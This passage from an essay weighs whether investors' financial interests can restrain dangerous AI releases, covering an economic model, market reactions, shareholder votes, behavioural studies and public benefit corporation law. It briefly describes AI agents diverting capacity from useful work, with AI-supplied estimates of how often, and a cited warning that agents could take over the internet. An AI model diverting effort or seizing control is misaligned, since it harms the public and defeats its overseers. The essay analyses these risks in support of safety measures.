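Cutting AI investment isn't always an improvement in Pinter's model. He extends the model to two industries, one making software and the other devices, with final products needing both. If device makers install more AI capacity, they produce more devices, which makes software relatively scarce and expensive. Useful work in the software industry then pays better, so agents there divert less. When this reduction outweighs any extra diversion among device makers, the whole economy becomes safer.

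In his numerical example, agents divert about 61% of capacity in software and 0.25% in devices. An extra unit of capacity installed by software firms raises total diversion by about 0.63 units, while one installed by device makers lowers total diversion by about 0.02 units. Left to themselves, investors put too much into software and too little into devices. A small tax on AI capacity helps if software firms pay it and does harm if device makers pay it. If both pay the same tax, people gain overall because the benefit from taxing software firms outweighs the harm from taxing device makers.

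Pinter repeated the exercise with 27 combinations of parameters. Adding a little device capacity made people better off in 25 of them, but reduced total diversion in only 14. In the other 11 of those 25, the gain from production outweighed the extra risk. The safety benefit disappears when buyers can easily replace software with devices, because software then doesn't become valuable enough to draw its agents back to useful work.

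This complicates the portfolio argument, since a universal owner would have to know which AI spending to discourage and might increase the danger by guessing wrong. Still, the exception depends on how industries affect one another, and it is no reason for an investor to want every firm to expand as fast as possible.

### How large the loss is

Pinter had no data on how much capacity real AI agents divert, so he asked four AI models, labelled as versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok, for estimates. Each gave three sets of answers about an imaginary group of 10,000 software firms over one year. His prompt defined a common loss as an event that destroys at least 5% of total output.

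With the central answers, agents divert between 1% and 6.6% of capacity, and the probability of a common loss is between 0.1% and 1.3%. People would keep 80% to 90% of their income after such a loss. Each case has only one equilibrium, and the prospect of a common loss adds no more than 0.13 percentage points to diversion. Multiplying each probability by the income lost gives an expected loss of about 0.01% to 0.24% of a year's income. If these figures were right, investors would have a financial reason to pay for cheap safeguards but not for a long and costly delay.

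Pinter's figures deserve little weight, as he makes fairly clear. Low diversion is mostly an input to the calculation, because AI models supplied it and his equations only added the effect of the common risk. It's also odd to rely on AI models to estimate how often AI agents misbehave. The same models supplied 36 further scenarios, two of which imply probabilities of common loss of about 68% and 83%. A common loss in this exercise costs people a fraction of their income and kills nobody, so we couldn't use even a perfect estimate of it to work out how much investors should pay to prevent extinction.

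Human experts have given more alarming figures. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts they surveyed gave 18 of the 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 if nothing changes. But their definition of catastrophic includes any financial loss of at least $100 billion. For investors who together own $100 trillion, a $100 billion loss is 0.1% of their wealth, which many of them would barely notice. The figures therefore support the portfolio argument less than they seem to, unless the experts had far worse outcomes in mind.

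### The fall in AI shares on 14 September 2026

Share prices are also evidence, because they reflect what investors do with their own money. On Saturday 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on AI companies to slow improvements in their models' capabilities. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI said they agreed. When markets opened on Monday, AI shares fell around the world.

The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry’s biggest names sound the alarm* reports early falls of 1.7% in the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by large technology companies, and 6% in the Philadelphia index of chip makers. The chip maker Nvidia lost 3.5%, and SoftBank, a Japanese investor in OpenAI, lost as much as 13.2%.

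The simplest explanation is that investors expected a slowdown to reduce AI companies' profits. They may also have thought a slowdown unlikely. Deutsche Bank found it hard to imagine firms stepping back voluntarily while their rivals pushed ahead. If the news made a slowdown only 20 percentage points more likely, and nothing else moved prices, a 6% fall in chip shares would imply that a slowdown that was sure to happen would cut their value by 30%. Investors with much of their money in those shares would have a strong financial reason to oppose restraint.

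But other things did move prices. Amodei had also warned that within six to twelve months AI agents might be able to take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Altman said OpenAI wouldn't sell shares to the public in 2026, citing safety. Investors were already worried about AI companies' debts and rising borrowing costs. Some may have sold because they feared the slowdown and others because they feared the technology, and we can't infer their reasons from the fall in price.

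A diversified investor also doesn't necessarily lose money when AI shares fall. If AI companies make up 20% of a portfolio and fall by 6%, the portfolio loses 1.2% unless its other holdings rise, and a 1.5% rise in those would make up the loss. Testing the portfolio argument would require knowing whether companies outside AI gained from the prospect of a slowdown, after allowing for everything else that happened that day. Even that test would miss a danger that investors don't believe in. The fund manager Michael Burry, who bet against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, dismissed the warnings as "hype and puffery". If most investors agreed with him, prices would reflect the cost of restraint but not the benefit of reducing the danger.

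Early trading on one day also can't show what investors will think later. By late November the Nasdaq 100 had fallen 20% before it partly recovered, a fall Portfolio.hu attributes to doubts about whether AI spending will pay off and to trouble at Nvidia. So investors can lose far more from ordinary disappointment with AI than they lost that Monday morning.

Some investors could still gain from safety rules. Ipek Ozkardeskaya, an analyst at the bank Swissquote, pointed out that AI companies' leases, debts and power contracts remain even if demand grows more slowly than they expected. Lenders to a data centre have good reason to fear a sudden halt after an accident. If credible rules made a halt less likely, they might accept a lower interest rate, which would make it easier for AI firms to raise money. Lenders would therefore favour predictable rules, though perhaps not the long delays that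 a very dangerous model might require. Shareholders have had less reason to worry, because optimism about AI was the main driver of stock market gains over the previous year, according to AFP's *Slow the AI race?* (2026).

### What investors ask for

If large investors thought that an AI catastrophe seriously threatened their portfolios, they would presumably ask AI firms about it. SOC Investment Group's *Artificial Intelligence*, a web page from an American group that works with union pension funds, notes that even the leading AI developers acknowledge "significant, and perhaps existential, risks to society". But when the group filed proposals at Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle in late 2026, it instead asked each company to report how much revenue its AI products earn, and how much they would have to earn to give a competitive return on the money spent.

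This is a sensible thing to ask of companies that have committed hundreds of billions of dollars to data centres. It might even slow AI down, if the reports showed poor returns and shareholders demanded less spending. But any restraint would depend on profits, as Aster's did. If the returns were excellent, the same shareholders would have a reason to demand more spending, however dangerous the resulting models were.

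Britain's Pensions Regulator also asked trustees to think about AI in guidance issued on 22 October 2026. Professional Pensions' *TPR publishes guidance to help guard against 'hidden' AI portfolio exposure* (2026) describes the regulator's main concern as concentration risk, the danger of having too much money in investments that could all fall together. Eight large technology companies make up about a quarter of the MSCI World, a widely used index of shares in developed countries. In June, Nest, Britain's largest workplace pension scheme, had about 11% of its £68.4 billion (roughly £7.5 billion) in eleven chip and data-centre companies.

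Actuarial Post's *TPR guidance on “hidden” AI risks in pension portfolios* says trustees should add up their direct and indirect exposure to AI across the whole portfolio and check whether diversification would still protect them in a downturn. The law firm A&O Shearman's *UK Pensions* (2026) adds that they should test the effect of a "severe but plausible" fall in AI-related assets, question their fund managers about it, and plan how to calm members who might otherwise make bad decisions.

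The guidance protects pensions from a crash in AI shares, which is different from protecting people from AI. A government order to pause a dangerous model could cause such a crash, so a trustee who followed the guidance might treat restraint as a financial risk to prepare for. Trustees usually prepare by selling some AI shares, which makes the pension scheme safer but doesn't make the models any safer. However, a scheme with less money in AI would lose less from a delay, so its trustees might be more willing to vote for one.

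### How shareholders have voted

Shareholders have so far rejected most proposals about AI. In June 2026, SHARE asked the Canadian e-commerce software company Shopify to commit to respecting human rights and following international standards when it uses AI. Shopify's board called the proposal a "solution in search of a problem". BetaKit's *Shopify shareholders vote down responsible AI proposal* (2026) reports that 86.14% of the votes went against it.

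That result reflects who controls Shopify more than what investors want. Its founder, Tobi Lütke, has a special share that gives him 40% of the votes. SHARE estimates that 26.70% of independent shareholders supported the proposal. Randall (2026), in *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low*, reports that shareholder proposals on all subjects received average support of 27.9% in 2026. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that independent investors were no more hostile to this proposal than to most others.

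Walmart's investors also rejected a proposal on how AI affects workers' well-being (Reuters, *Walmart investors reject AI workplace report*, 2026). The Quebec investor group MÉDAC asked 14 Canadian companies to sign the federal government's voluntary code on AI, and shareholders at nine of them voted against the proposal. MÉDAC withdrew it at some of the others after talking to the company, which can mean that a proposal achieved something without a vote.

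According to EIN Presswire's *The 2026 Proxy Season*, about 7% of shareholder proposals on all subjects that reached a vote in 2026 won a majority, down from 14% in 2025, and nearly all the successful ones concerned corporate governance. The staff of the American securities regulator had largely stopped reviewing companies' requests to leave proposals off the ballot, so 2026 may be a poor guide to other years.

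The best counter-example is Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which owns small stakes in thousands of companies and is about as close to a universal owner as any real investor. In June 2026 it backed a push for Alphabet, Google's parent company, to explain how it monitors governments' use of its cloud and AI services. The investors behind the campaign have $1.15 trillion in assets, according to Nolan (2026) in *World’s largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight*. Large diversified investors are evidently willing to challenge an AI company in public. However, they asked only for an explanation, and Alphabet's two founders hold about half of its votes.

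None of these proposals asked a company to delay or cancel a dangerous model, so the votes don't show how diversified investors would respond to one that did. Index funds couldn't have voted on such a proposal at OpenAI or Anthropic during the 2026 voting season, because neither company's shares were publicly traded, though Anthropic was planning a public offering.

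## The practical case for appealing to investors

Suppose a campaigner wants investors to make the request that was missing from all the 2026 proposals. She has ten minutes with the trustees of a pension fund that owns shares in Aster, and she thinks Aster's next model could kill a great many people. She can tell the trustees that Aster has no right to endanger strangers, or that a catastrophe would ruin their members' pensions.

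A supporter of the pension speech can agree that the danger to the public is the moral reason for restraint and that investors' losses are only an incentive. He would still advise the speaker to talk about pensions, because preventing a catastrophe matters more than the trustees' motives. He would add that investors have power over AI firms today, that people who disagree about morality can still agree on what a firm should do, and that trustees can learn that restraint is profitable without forgetting that it is right.

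### Lives and motives

If the pension speech is more likely to get the model cancelled, the campaigner has a strong reason to give it. Refusing would keep her message pure but leave strangers at greater risk. But she has to believe what she says, because the trustees are entitled to the truth about their members' money and the evidence that restraint is profitable is mixed.

But the speech that works better today may not save more lives in the long run. Suppose the trustees will face ten decisions about dangerous models. Restraint would pay in seven of them. In the other three, the expected profits are too large for restraint to pay, and the models are twice as dangerous. A financial appeal persuades the trustees 40% of the time when restraint pays and never when it doesn't, while a moral appeal persuades them 25% of the time in every case. If cancelling one of the seven models is worth one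 point and cancelling one of the other three is worth two, the financial appeal scores an average of 0.4 × 7 = 2.8 points and the moral appeal scores an average of 0.25 × (7 + 6) = 3.25.

The campaigner could also make both appeals. If neither weakens the other, she scores at least 2.8 + 0.25 × 6 = 4.3. If talk of money makes the trustees less responsive to the moral appeal, her score falls, but it stays above 3.25 unless the moral appeal loses more than 70% of its effect in the three unprofitable cases.

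I made up these numbers, and different ones would give a different answer, but they show what the dispute depends on. Anyone who cares more about saving lives than about firms' motives should want to know how much the financial reason weakens the moral one. Psychologists and economists have run experiments on that.

### Power that investors have now

A law on AI can take years to pass, and most of the people an AI system might endanger can't vote for the legislators who write it. A pension fund, by contrast, can write to a company's board right away. Investors have the most leverage when a company needs their money, because they can set conditions before they hand it over. After that, they can only file a proposal, and the founders may outvote them.

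Climate campaigns suggest that this power is real but unreliable. In February 2024, the asset management arms of JPMorgan and State Street left Climate Action 100+, the investor campaign against emissions, and BlackRock moved its membership to its international business. American politicians had been attacking such campaigns for some time, and the managers had come to see membership as a legal and political risk to themselves. Their clients were as exposed to climate damage as before, so the portfolio argument was no weaker.

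An appeal to investors' interest therefore usually has to work through managers, who have interests of their own. The campaigner should still appeal to investors. If investors' power may not last, she should use it while she can, but she shouldn't make the public's safety depend on it.

### Agreeing without a shared theory

The defence's best account of moral disagreement comes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whose *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) argues that people can agree on a particular decision without agreeing on the theory that justifies it. Some people want to protect endangered species because they think we have duties to nature, others because species keep ecosystems stable, and others because an obscure plant may contain a medicine. They can all support the same law. The philosopher Jacques Maritain described similar agreement among the committee of thinkers that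 UNESCO consulted on human rights in the 1940s. One member said they agreed about the rights "on condition that no one asks us why".

A nun who manages her order's savings, a pension trustee and a utilitarian investor could all vote against releasing a model that helps users make a new disease. The nun thinks endangering the innocent is a sin, the trustee fears losses to his fund, and the utilitarian has estimated how many people would die. They can vote the same way without settling their philosophical differences. If they had to settle them first, they would be too late to stop the release.

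Agreements of this kind work best on yes-or-no questions. The three might agree that Aster must not release a model that fails a certain test. But if they had to decide how many months Aster should spend making the model safer, the trustee would want to stop when further delay cost his fund more than it saved, and the other two would probably want to continue. They would then have to explain their reasons, and they would no longer agree.

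Their agreement may also be fragile. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls distinguished an overlapping consensus, in which people support an arrangement for different moral reasons, from a modus vivendi, which is more like a treaty that rival states keep because it suits them at present and will break if the balance of power shifts. The nun and the utilitarian have something close to an overlapping consensus. The trustee's vote is part of a modus vivendi, because he will change sides when the price of AI shares rises far enough. Sunstein's argument gives the campaigner a good reason to accept the trustee's vote this year, but it doesn't give any grounds for expecting him to vote the same way next year.

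### Whether a second reason can do harm

Adding a reason for restraint does not logically weaken the reasons already there. Trustees who hear that restraint protects pensions can still believe that Aster has no right to endanger strangers, just as a nurse can care for her patients and also want her salary.

The difficulty is that if shareholders' gains count in favour of restraint, their losses usually count against it. If saving $600 million is a reason to delay the model, then losing $1 billion by delaying looks like a reason to release it. A board that uses the saving to help justify restraint will find it awkward to exclude shareholders' money from the decision later.

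People who want to persuade a board can mention that restraint is profitable, but the directors shouldn't use profitability to decide whether they may endanger people. Similarly, a judge may be glad that the public will like her verdict, and the court's press office may mention it. But she may not consider popularity when she decides whether the defendant is guilty, because she would then have to count unpopularity against a verdict too.

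This distinction is hard for a board to maintain because its members hear both arguments at the same meeting, and whether people can maintain it is a psychological question.

### The climate treaty

The closest detailed version of this debate is about climate treaties. In *Climate Change Justice* (2010), the law professors Eric Posner and David Weisbach argued that a treaty is feasible only if every state believes it will be better off as a result. They called this condition International Paretianism, after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, and presented it as a practical limit, not an ethical principle. They reasoned that no world government can force a state to sign, so a treaty that asks the United States or China to lose money for the sake of justice will fail, and poor countries will suffer most. Posner and Weisbach accepted that rich countries should help poor ones, but thought they should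 do so separately from the climate treaty.

Suppose burning coal saves a large country $10 billion a year, but the resulting climate damage costs it $4 billion a year and a low-lying neighbour $20 billion. Stopping would leave the two countries $14 billion a year better off in total, but the large country would lose $6 billion, so it won't sign a treaty to stop unless someone covers that loss. If no third country will pay, a treaty that satisfies Posner and Weisbach's condition requires the neighbour to pay the polluter between $6 billion and $20 billion a year to stop burning coal.

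The philosopher Stephen Gardiner objects to this condition in *Debating Climate Ethics* (2016), which he wrote with Weisbach as his opponent. He argues that it lets the powerful set the terms, and that asking victims to pay for their own safety resembles extortion. He also doubts that self-interest is as practical as it sounds. Governments usually judge their interests over a few years, but much of the harm will come later, so a treaty can suit every government that signs it and still pass the damage on to future generations.

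Weisbach replies that self-interest, properly understood, already gives countries enough reason to stop emitting, since their emissions harm them too. He thinks theories of climate justice require so much redistribution that they hinder action on climate change. John Broome takes a position between the two in *Climate Matters* (2012). Because emissions are wasteful, he argues, the world could in principle cut them without making anybody worse off, if the present generation paid for clean energy by leaving less wealth of other kinds to its descendants. He thinks this would be unjust, because it would in effect compensate polluters for stopping a harm they had no right to cause, but he would still prefer it to another few decades of failed negotiations.

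The same applies to AI firms. Suppose again that delaying a model would save Aster's shareholders $600 million and cost them $1 billion. They would agree to wait if somebody paid them a little over $400 million. A government might do so indirectly, by promising to buy a safer version next year. The delay could be worth the money. But Aster's shareholders would have received over $400 million for not endangering people, while a firm that had never built a dangerous model would have received nothing.

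Whether this is extortion depends on whether Aster makes a threat. A firm that threatens to release the model unless the government pays is extorting money. A firm that only follows its shareholders' interests makes no threat, but the government faces the same choice. In either case, the government can pay without accepting that it owed the money. A family that pays a ransom doesn't concede that the kidnapper had a right to it, and few people would blame them for putting the child's life first. Posner and Weisbach are therefore right to defend such payments, though Gardiner is also right to condemn anyone who extorts them.

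The parallel fails in other respects, most of which weaken the case for appealing to investors. Posner and Weisbach's argument assumes that no authority exists above states, but companies are subject to governments, which can forbid a release whether or not shareholders agree. Calling a moral demand on an AI firm infeasible may therefore only mean that no law yet requires the firm to meet it.

States also represent nearly all the people who live in them, including those who own nothing. Even the poorest country can send a delegation to a climate conference, but a subsistence farmer has no delegate at Aster's annual meeting. Climate negotiators can also accept a slightly warmer world in exchange for money, because much of the damage comes gradually and some of it is repairable, but they can't make that kind of trade with extinction.

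The appeal to investors is in one respect stronger for AI than for coal, because an AI catastrophe could harm the shareholders themselves, whereas many of the people who profit from coal will die before the worst of the warming. Gardiner's worry about later generations is therefore less serious for AI, at least if the danger is as near as many researchers fear.

### Fines at Israeli day-care centres

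The best-known evidence that a financial reason can displace a moral one comes from ten private day-care centres in Haifa. Parents were supposed to collect their children by four o'clock, and if they were late, a teacher had to wait with the child. For *A Fine is a Price* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini counted late arrivals for 20 weeks in 1998. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) for each child collected more than ten minutes late. Twelve weeks later they dropped it without explanation.

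| Average late pick-ups per centre per week | First 4 weeks | Next 12 weeks | Last 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres, with a fine in the middle period | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres with no fine | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

The fine doubled the number of late parents, and they kept coming late after it ended. Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and say that their data can't refute either. Parents may have inferred from the small fine that the centre would do nothing worse. Before, they didn't know what it would do to someone who was often late, and it might have expelled the child. Or the fine may have changed how parents saw the teacher, from a kind person whose patience they shouldn't abuse to someone selling a service.

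Both explanations could also apply to a company's directors. Suppose Aster's investors announce that a disaster would cost their other holdings $2 billion. Under the information explanation, the directors might take this as the most that shareholders will ever hold against them. Under the social norms explanation, they might start to see safety as something to buy when it is cheap.

The comparison is loose, though. The fine was a new charge, while investors' losses in a catastrophe are real whether or not anybody mentions them. The fine was also tiny, and Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough one would have worked. They point out that many American day-care centres charge heavily for lateness and seem to have few late parents.

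Later researchers have only partly confirmed the result. When legal scholars described the day-care case in an online survey, respondents said they would be late less often if there were a fine, and returned to their original answers once it was removed. A second version about income tax produced the same pattern. People may behave less well than they say they would in a survey, but the effect still did not appear where one might have expected it.

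In *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019) paid people in advance to do a tedious task. Anyone who broke the agreement kept the money but left a partner with extra work. In different versions, the person who broke it paid the partner nothing, a small fine, or a fine in proportion to the extra work. When there was a fine, people whom a separate measure classed as concerned for others did less and self-interested people did more, so average performance was the same in all three versions.

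Kornhauser and colleagues then had people pay the fine to the experimenter instead of the partner, so that it looked like a punishment and nobody could regard it as buying the partner's help. This time the fine made the people who cared about others *more* likely to keep their agreement. A financial penalty can therefore support a moral motive if people understand that it is for doing something wrong. A pension fund does something similar when it votes against a director for endangering the public. If the fund only sends Aster an estimate of its portfolio losses, the directors may well read the estimate as a price.

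Ireland's charge for plastic shopping bags is a larger example. In 2002 the government began charging shoppers 15 cents a bag, and bag use fell by around 90%. In *The Moral Economy* (2016), the economist Samuel Bowles contrasts this with Haifa and suggests that the Irish charge worked so well because the government had first campaigned against litter, so people saw paying for a bag as a small disgrace. Ireland had no comparison group, so we can't tell how much of the fall came from shame and how much from the 15 cents.

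### Car-sharing and tyre pressure

Experiments on messages are closer to the campaigner's case than fines are, because she only wants to change what she says, not what people have to pay. Cardiff University's *Environmental behaviour* (2012) describes an experiment in which the psychologist Laurel Evans and colleagues asked 80 students at Cardiff to read about car-sharing. One group read that it saves money, another that it is good for the environment, and a control group read neither. At the end, each student had to throw away a sheet of paper in a room with a general waste bin and a recycling box.

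Students who had read the environmental reason recycled significantly more than the control group, but students who had read the financial reason did not. A second experiment with 50 students added a group that read both reasons, and these students also recycled no more than the control group. This result should worry the campaigner, because the added financial reason seems to have cancelled the effect of the environmental one.

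However, the study had only fifty students in four groups, or about a dozen in each, so the result could have changed if two or three of them had chosen differently. Students who read the financial reason also recycled about as much as those who read no reason. The financial reason therefore failed to increase recycling but did not reduce it, although the university's announcement says that promoting the financial benefits "can inhibit" other green behaviour.

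Geiger, Brick and colleagues (2021) combined 38 studies of such spillover, with 26,613 participants, in *More green than gray*. On average, encouraging people to do one green thing changed their other green behaviour by 0.01 standard deviations, which is practically nothing, and raised their intentions by 0.15. Psychologists usually call an effect of 0.2 small. The largest study, of 17,636 people affected by a plastic bag charge, found a spillover of 0.03.

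Appeals to what is right had more positive spillover than appeals to personal gain, by about 0.23 (95% interval 0.10 to 0.37). To Geiger and colleagues' surprise, appeals that combined the two did better still, by a further 0.24. This is the opposite of what happened in Cardiff, but only six of the 63 effects came from combined appeals, and the interval for the further gain reaches down to zero. Geiger and colleagues also warn that all of the studies were far too small to detect effects of the size they report. Overall, the evidence slightly favours giving both reasons, but it is too weak to rely on heavily.

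In *Comparing the effectiveness of monetary versus moral motives in environmental campaigning* (2013), Bolderdijk, Steg and colleagues tested whether a financial appeal gets people to do even what it recommends. They put signs beside the pumps at a petrol station in Virginia, offering a coupon for a free tyre check. On different days the signs appealed to the environment, the driver's finances or safety, or gave none of these reasons. Over 22 days, drivers took 11 coupons from the environmental sign, 7 from the plain one, 5 from the safety one and none from the financial one.

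Bolderdijk and colleagues' explanation is that people would rather think of themselves as green than greedy. In an earlier questionnaire, 98 Dutch drivers expected to feel slightly better about checking their tyres for the environment's sake than for the money, with averages of 5.66 and 5.15 on a seven-point scale. The difference just missed statistical significance. In a second questionnaire, 51 students preferred the environmental sign to the financial one, and the preference was stronger after a task that made them think about themselves.

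The petrol station result rests on 23 coupons, so it shows at most that an appeal to money can fail badly when little money is at stake. Bolderdijk and colleagues say that financial appeals may work better for purchases such as home insulation, where the savings are large and people don't know about them. A trustee with a $100 billion fund is more like a homeowner considering insulation than a driver checking tyre pressure. The safety sign also appealed to self-interest, and drivers did take coupons from it, though too few for a firm comparison. People may mind appeals to their own survival less than appeals to their finances.

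The prominence of a financial argument may matter as well as its content. In one study of charitable giving, thank-you gifts discouraged donors, especially those who had given most the year before. In an online experiment, the gift reduced donations only when it was visually striking. If the same is true of arguments, a financial reason on page four of a letter should do less damage than one in the headline.

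All of this assumes that messages change behaviour much. *(Ineffective) Messages to Encourage Recycling* (2013) reports an experiment in Peru with nine recycling messages, some about the environment and some about social benefits or what the neighbours did. None had a significant effect, but giving households a free bin did. *What we can learn from five naturalistic field experiments* (2020) reports attempts to stop 68,915 employees of a large organisation driving to work alone, using letters, emails, personal travel plans and non-cash rewards. The effects ranged from −0.01 to 0.05 standard deviations. Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues reanalysed 144 estimates of the effects of such efforts in *No evidence for effectiveness of behavioral interventions to mitigate climate change*. After allowing for journals' preference for positive results, they found no evidence of any effect.

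If messages do little good, as in these cases, a badly chosen one probably does little harm. The Peruvian bin result also suggests that the campaigner should spend less time on her wording and more on making it easier for trustees to vote for restraint.

### Moral arguments at work

Unlike a driver at a petrol station, a manager has to defend decisions to colleagues and owners. In *The money or the morals*, Mayer, Ashford and colleagues (2019) studied employees who tried to persuade their managers to act on a social issue such as poverty or the environment. Mayer and colleagues conclude that moral language is more effective than a business case, especially when the speaker ties the moral language to the organisation's own values or mission, although employees tend to think that they should make a business case.

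The American Psychological Association's *Advocating for social issues at work more likely to succeed linking morality* (2019) describes three surveys. In the first, of 141 working adults, those who had raised a social issue with management reported the most success when they had used moral arguments that fitted the company's values. The other two, of 88 and 305 pairs of employees and managers, gave similar results. In the survey of 305 pairs, managers also said whether they would feel guilty about refusing, and Mayer and colleagues found that this expected guilt explained the effect better than any wish to do good.

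The surveys can't establish that moral language persuaded the managers. Employees know their managers, and may save moral arguments for those who already agree. Mayer and colleagues avoided this problem in one experiment, which asked 170 adults to imagine being supervisors at a manufacturing company and judge an employee's case for a green technology. The economic argument worked better than the moral one. Mayer suggests that because the job was imaginary, participants answered as they thought managers ought to. That may be so, but the participants could also be right about how managers think.

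In slides from a talk given before the work was published, Mayer (2016) reported that five studies had found no effect for the business case. The published results are less clear-cut, but they are still useful to the campaigner, because she can appeal to the values a company professes when it advertises a mission to benefit humanity. She can make a similar appeal to trustees, who take pride in their loyalty to ordinary savers, by asking whether those savers would want pensions that depended on risking other people's lives. In experiments on political disputes, from military spending to universal health care, moral arguments were also more persuasive when they drew on the listener's own moral values.

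*The Business Case for Diversity Backfires* (2023), by Oriane Georgeac and Aneeta Rattan, examines how a financial justification sounds to the people it concerns. They found that about four in five of the 500 largest American companies justified diversity on their websites by its benefits to the business, and fewer than one in twenty by fairness. They then showed statements of both kinds to gay and transgender professionals, women looking for technical jobs and Black students. On average, those who read a business case expected to feel about 11% less belonging at the company than those who read a fairness case. A statement that valued diversity without giving a reason did better than either.

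The people in these experiments were reacting to being valued for their usefulness. Members of the public might react similarly to an AI firm that promised not to kill them because their deaths would depress the stock market. They would be just as safe as if the firm had cited their rights, but they would have less reason to trust it, and the firm needs that trust if it wants the public to believe its safety reports. However, Georgeac and Rattan measured what people expected to feel, not whether companies that used the business case treated anybody worse.

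These experiments tested parents, students, drivers and office workers, and the most serious thing at stake was usually litter or lateness. None tested AI executives, the trustees of large funds or anybody deciding about a catastrophic risk. Executives who regularly deal with money might hardly notice another financial argument, or they might be especially ready to treat everything as a price. I don't think we can tell which from these experiments.

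Nobody has shown that a financial reason reliably destroys most of the force of a moral one. On the invented numbers above, it would have to do so for the campaigner to do better by never mentioning money. Evans's 50 students are the clearest case of this effect, but the larger body of work on spillover is mild evidence against it. The evidence also suggests that people keep their moral motives when a cost looks like a penalty for doing wrong, and are more likely to lose them when it looks like the price of doing as they please.

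### Using both reasons

The campaigner can therefore talk about pensions, provided that she puts the moral limit first and offers the investors' interest in support of it. Suppose the trustees agree to publish a statement, and have two drafts in front of them:

- "Aster must not release a model that fails its safety tests, because it has no right to put people's lives at risk. A catastrophe would also damage our members' savings."
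- "Aster should delay a model when the delay would protect the long-term value of our members' savings."

If we remove everything about savings, the first draft still bars Aster from releasing the model, but nothing remains of the second. The trustees could vote the same way this year under either draft, but only the first makes clear what they expect of Aster when AI shares go up.

The trustees should also settle what counts as too dangerous before anyone calculates what restraint would cost the fund. If they see the cost first, they will be tempted to choose a limit the fund can afford. Once they have set a limit, they can use the calculation to find the cheapest way of meeting it, decide which firms to press first, and recruit other funds that care only about returns.

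Sometimes the calculation will come out against restraint. The campaigner should then admit it and rely on the moral reason rather than look for a more convenient forecast. Trustees who catch her exaggerating will stop believing her about the danger as well. If Aster's shareholders want payment for holding back, she can support paying them in an emergency while saying publicly that they had no right to the money.

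Some trustees will reply that their duty to savers forbids them to vote for any restraint that loses money. She should still accept their votes when restraint pays, since those votes may save lives. But these trustees would be helping to enforce only part of a limit, and somebody other than Aster's investors would have to enforce the rest.

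## Writing the public's claim into charters and law

A firm can write the public's interest into its charter, the document that sets its purpose and its directors' powers, to bind itself to a limit that its investors won't enforce. OpenAI and Anthropic have both done something like this. Legislators and courts can also impose a limit.

It matters whether such an arrangement makes a firm consider people's interests, owe them a duty, or answer to their demands. A council planning a road may have to consider the noise for nearby residents, but it can still build the road. A hospital owes a newborn proper care, but she can't ask for it, so a parent or a court has to act for her. It owes an adult patient the same care, and she can demand it herself.

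### What a public benefit corporation changes

The directors of an ordinary American corporation must act in the company's best interests, which in practice mostly means its shareholders' interests. OpenAI Group and Anthropic are public benefit corporations (PBCs), whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company's conduct affects. Delaware, the legal home of most large listed American companies, created this form in 2013. According to the broadcaster CNA, a PBC must report on progress towards its purpose at least every two years, but the law doesn't require an independent audit.

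The difference between an ordinary corporation and a public benefit corporation (PBC) is clearest when somebody wants to buy the company. The law professor Stavros Gadinis, in La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, uses Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter as an example. Even if the directors had thought Musk was the wrong owner, refusing his offer would have breached their duty because it was so far above what their advisers thought Twitter was worth. A Delaware judge ruled in 2026 that a PBC's directors don't have to get the highest reasonable price.

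So the law permits a PBC's directors to give up money for the public's sake but rarely requires it. Anthropic told investors that its directors are safe from liability if they make informed, disinterested decisions that consider all three interests. Suppose Aster were a PBC, and its directors read the test results, discussed the danger and released the model anyway because the profits were so large. A court would probably let the decision stand unless no person of sound judgment could have approved it.

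Delaware's statute also provides that a PBC's directors owe no duty to a person merely because she has an interest in the public benefit or because the company's conduct affects her. Aster's directors would have to consider the people living near a chemical plant that the model might wreck, but under this provision the risk to those people would not by itself create a duty to them.

### Who can sue

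Only shareholders can sue a PBC's directors for neglecting the balance between profit and the public. Alone or together, they must own at least 2% of the stock or, if the company is listed on an exchange, at least $2 million worth.

Anthropic's share offering made such a suit much cheaper. The company filed its prospectus, Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), on 26 October, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The existing shares were worth about $1.1 trillion at the offer price of $83, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). At the offer price, 2% of the company would cost about $22 billion, but $2 million would buy about 24,000 shares, so a fairly small charity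 could now afford to sue.

Nobody can do this cheaply at OpenAI, which isn't listed on a stock exchange. Fortune (2026) reports that the non-profit OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of the company and Microsoft 27%. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that criticised OpenAI's restructuring, values the Foundation's stake at close to $200 billion. If that is right, 2% of the company is worth about $15 billion.

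Both companies therefore name humanity as the beneficiary of their work but give it no right to sue. The farmer in Chad would have to find an investor willing to sue for him, and the investor could drop the case at any time. His interests would count in court only through an investor, as they did in the portfolio calculation.

Shareholders can also abandon the public purpose. Since 2020, an ordinary majority of votes has been enough to turn a Delaware PBC into a conventional corporation, unless its charter requires a larger majority. If the charter were the only source of the public's claim, shareholders could remove that claim by vote.

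### OpenAI's rule and Anthropic's balance

OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The attorneys general of Delaware and California had the power to object to the change and used it to obtain conditions. Under the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the company's certificate of incorporation requires that, on safety and security issues, directors consider only the mission and not stockholders' financial interests. A committee of the non-profit's board can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.

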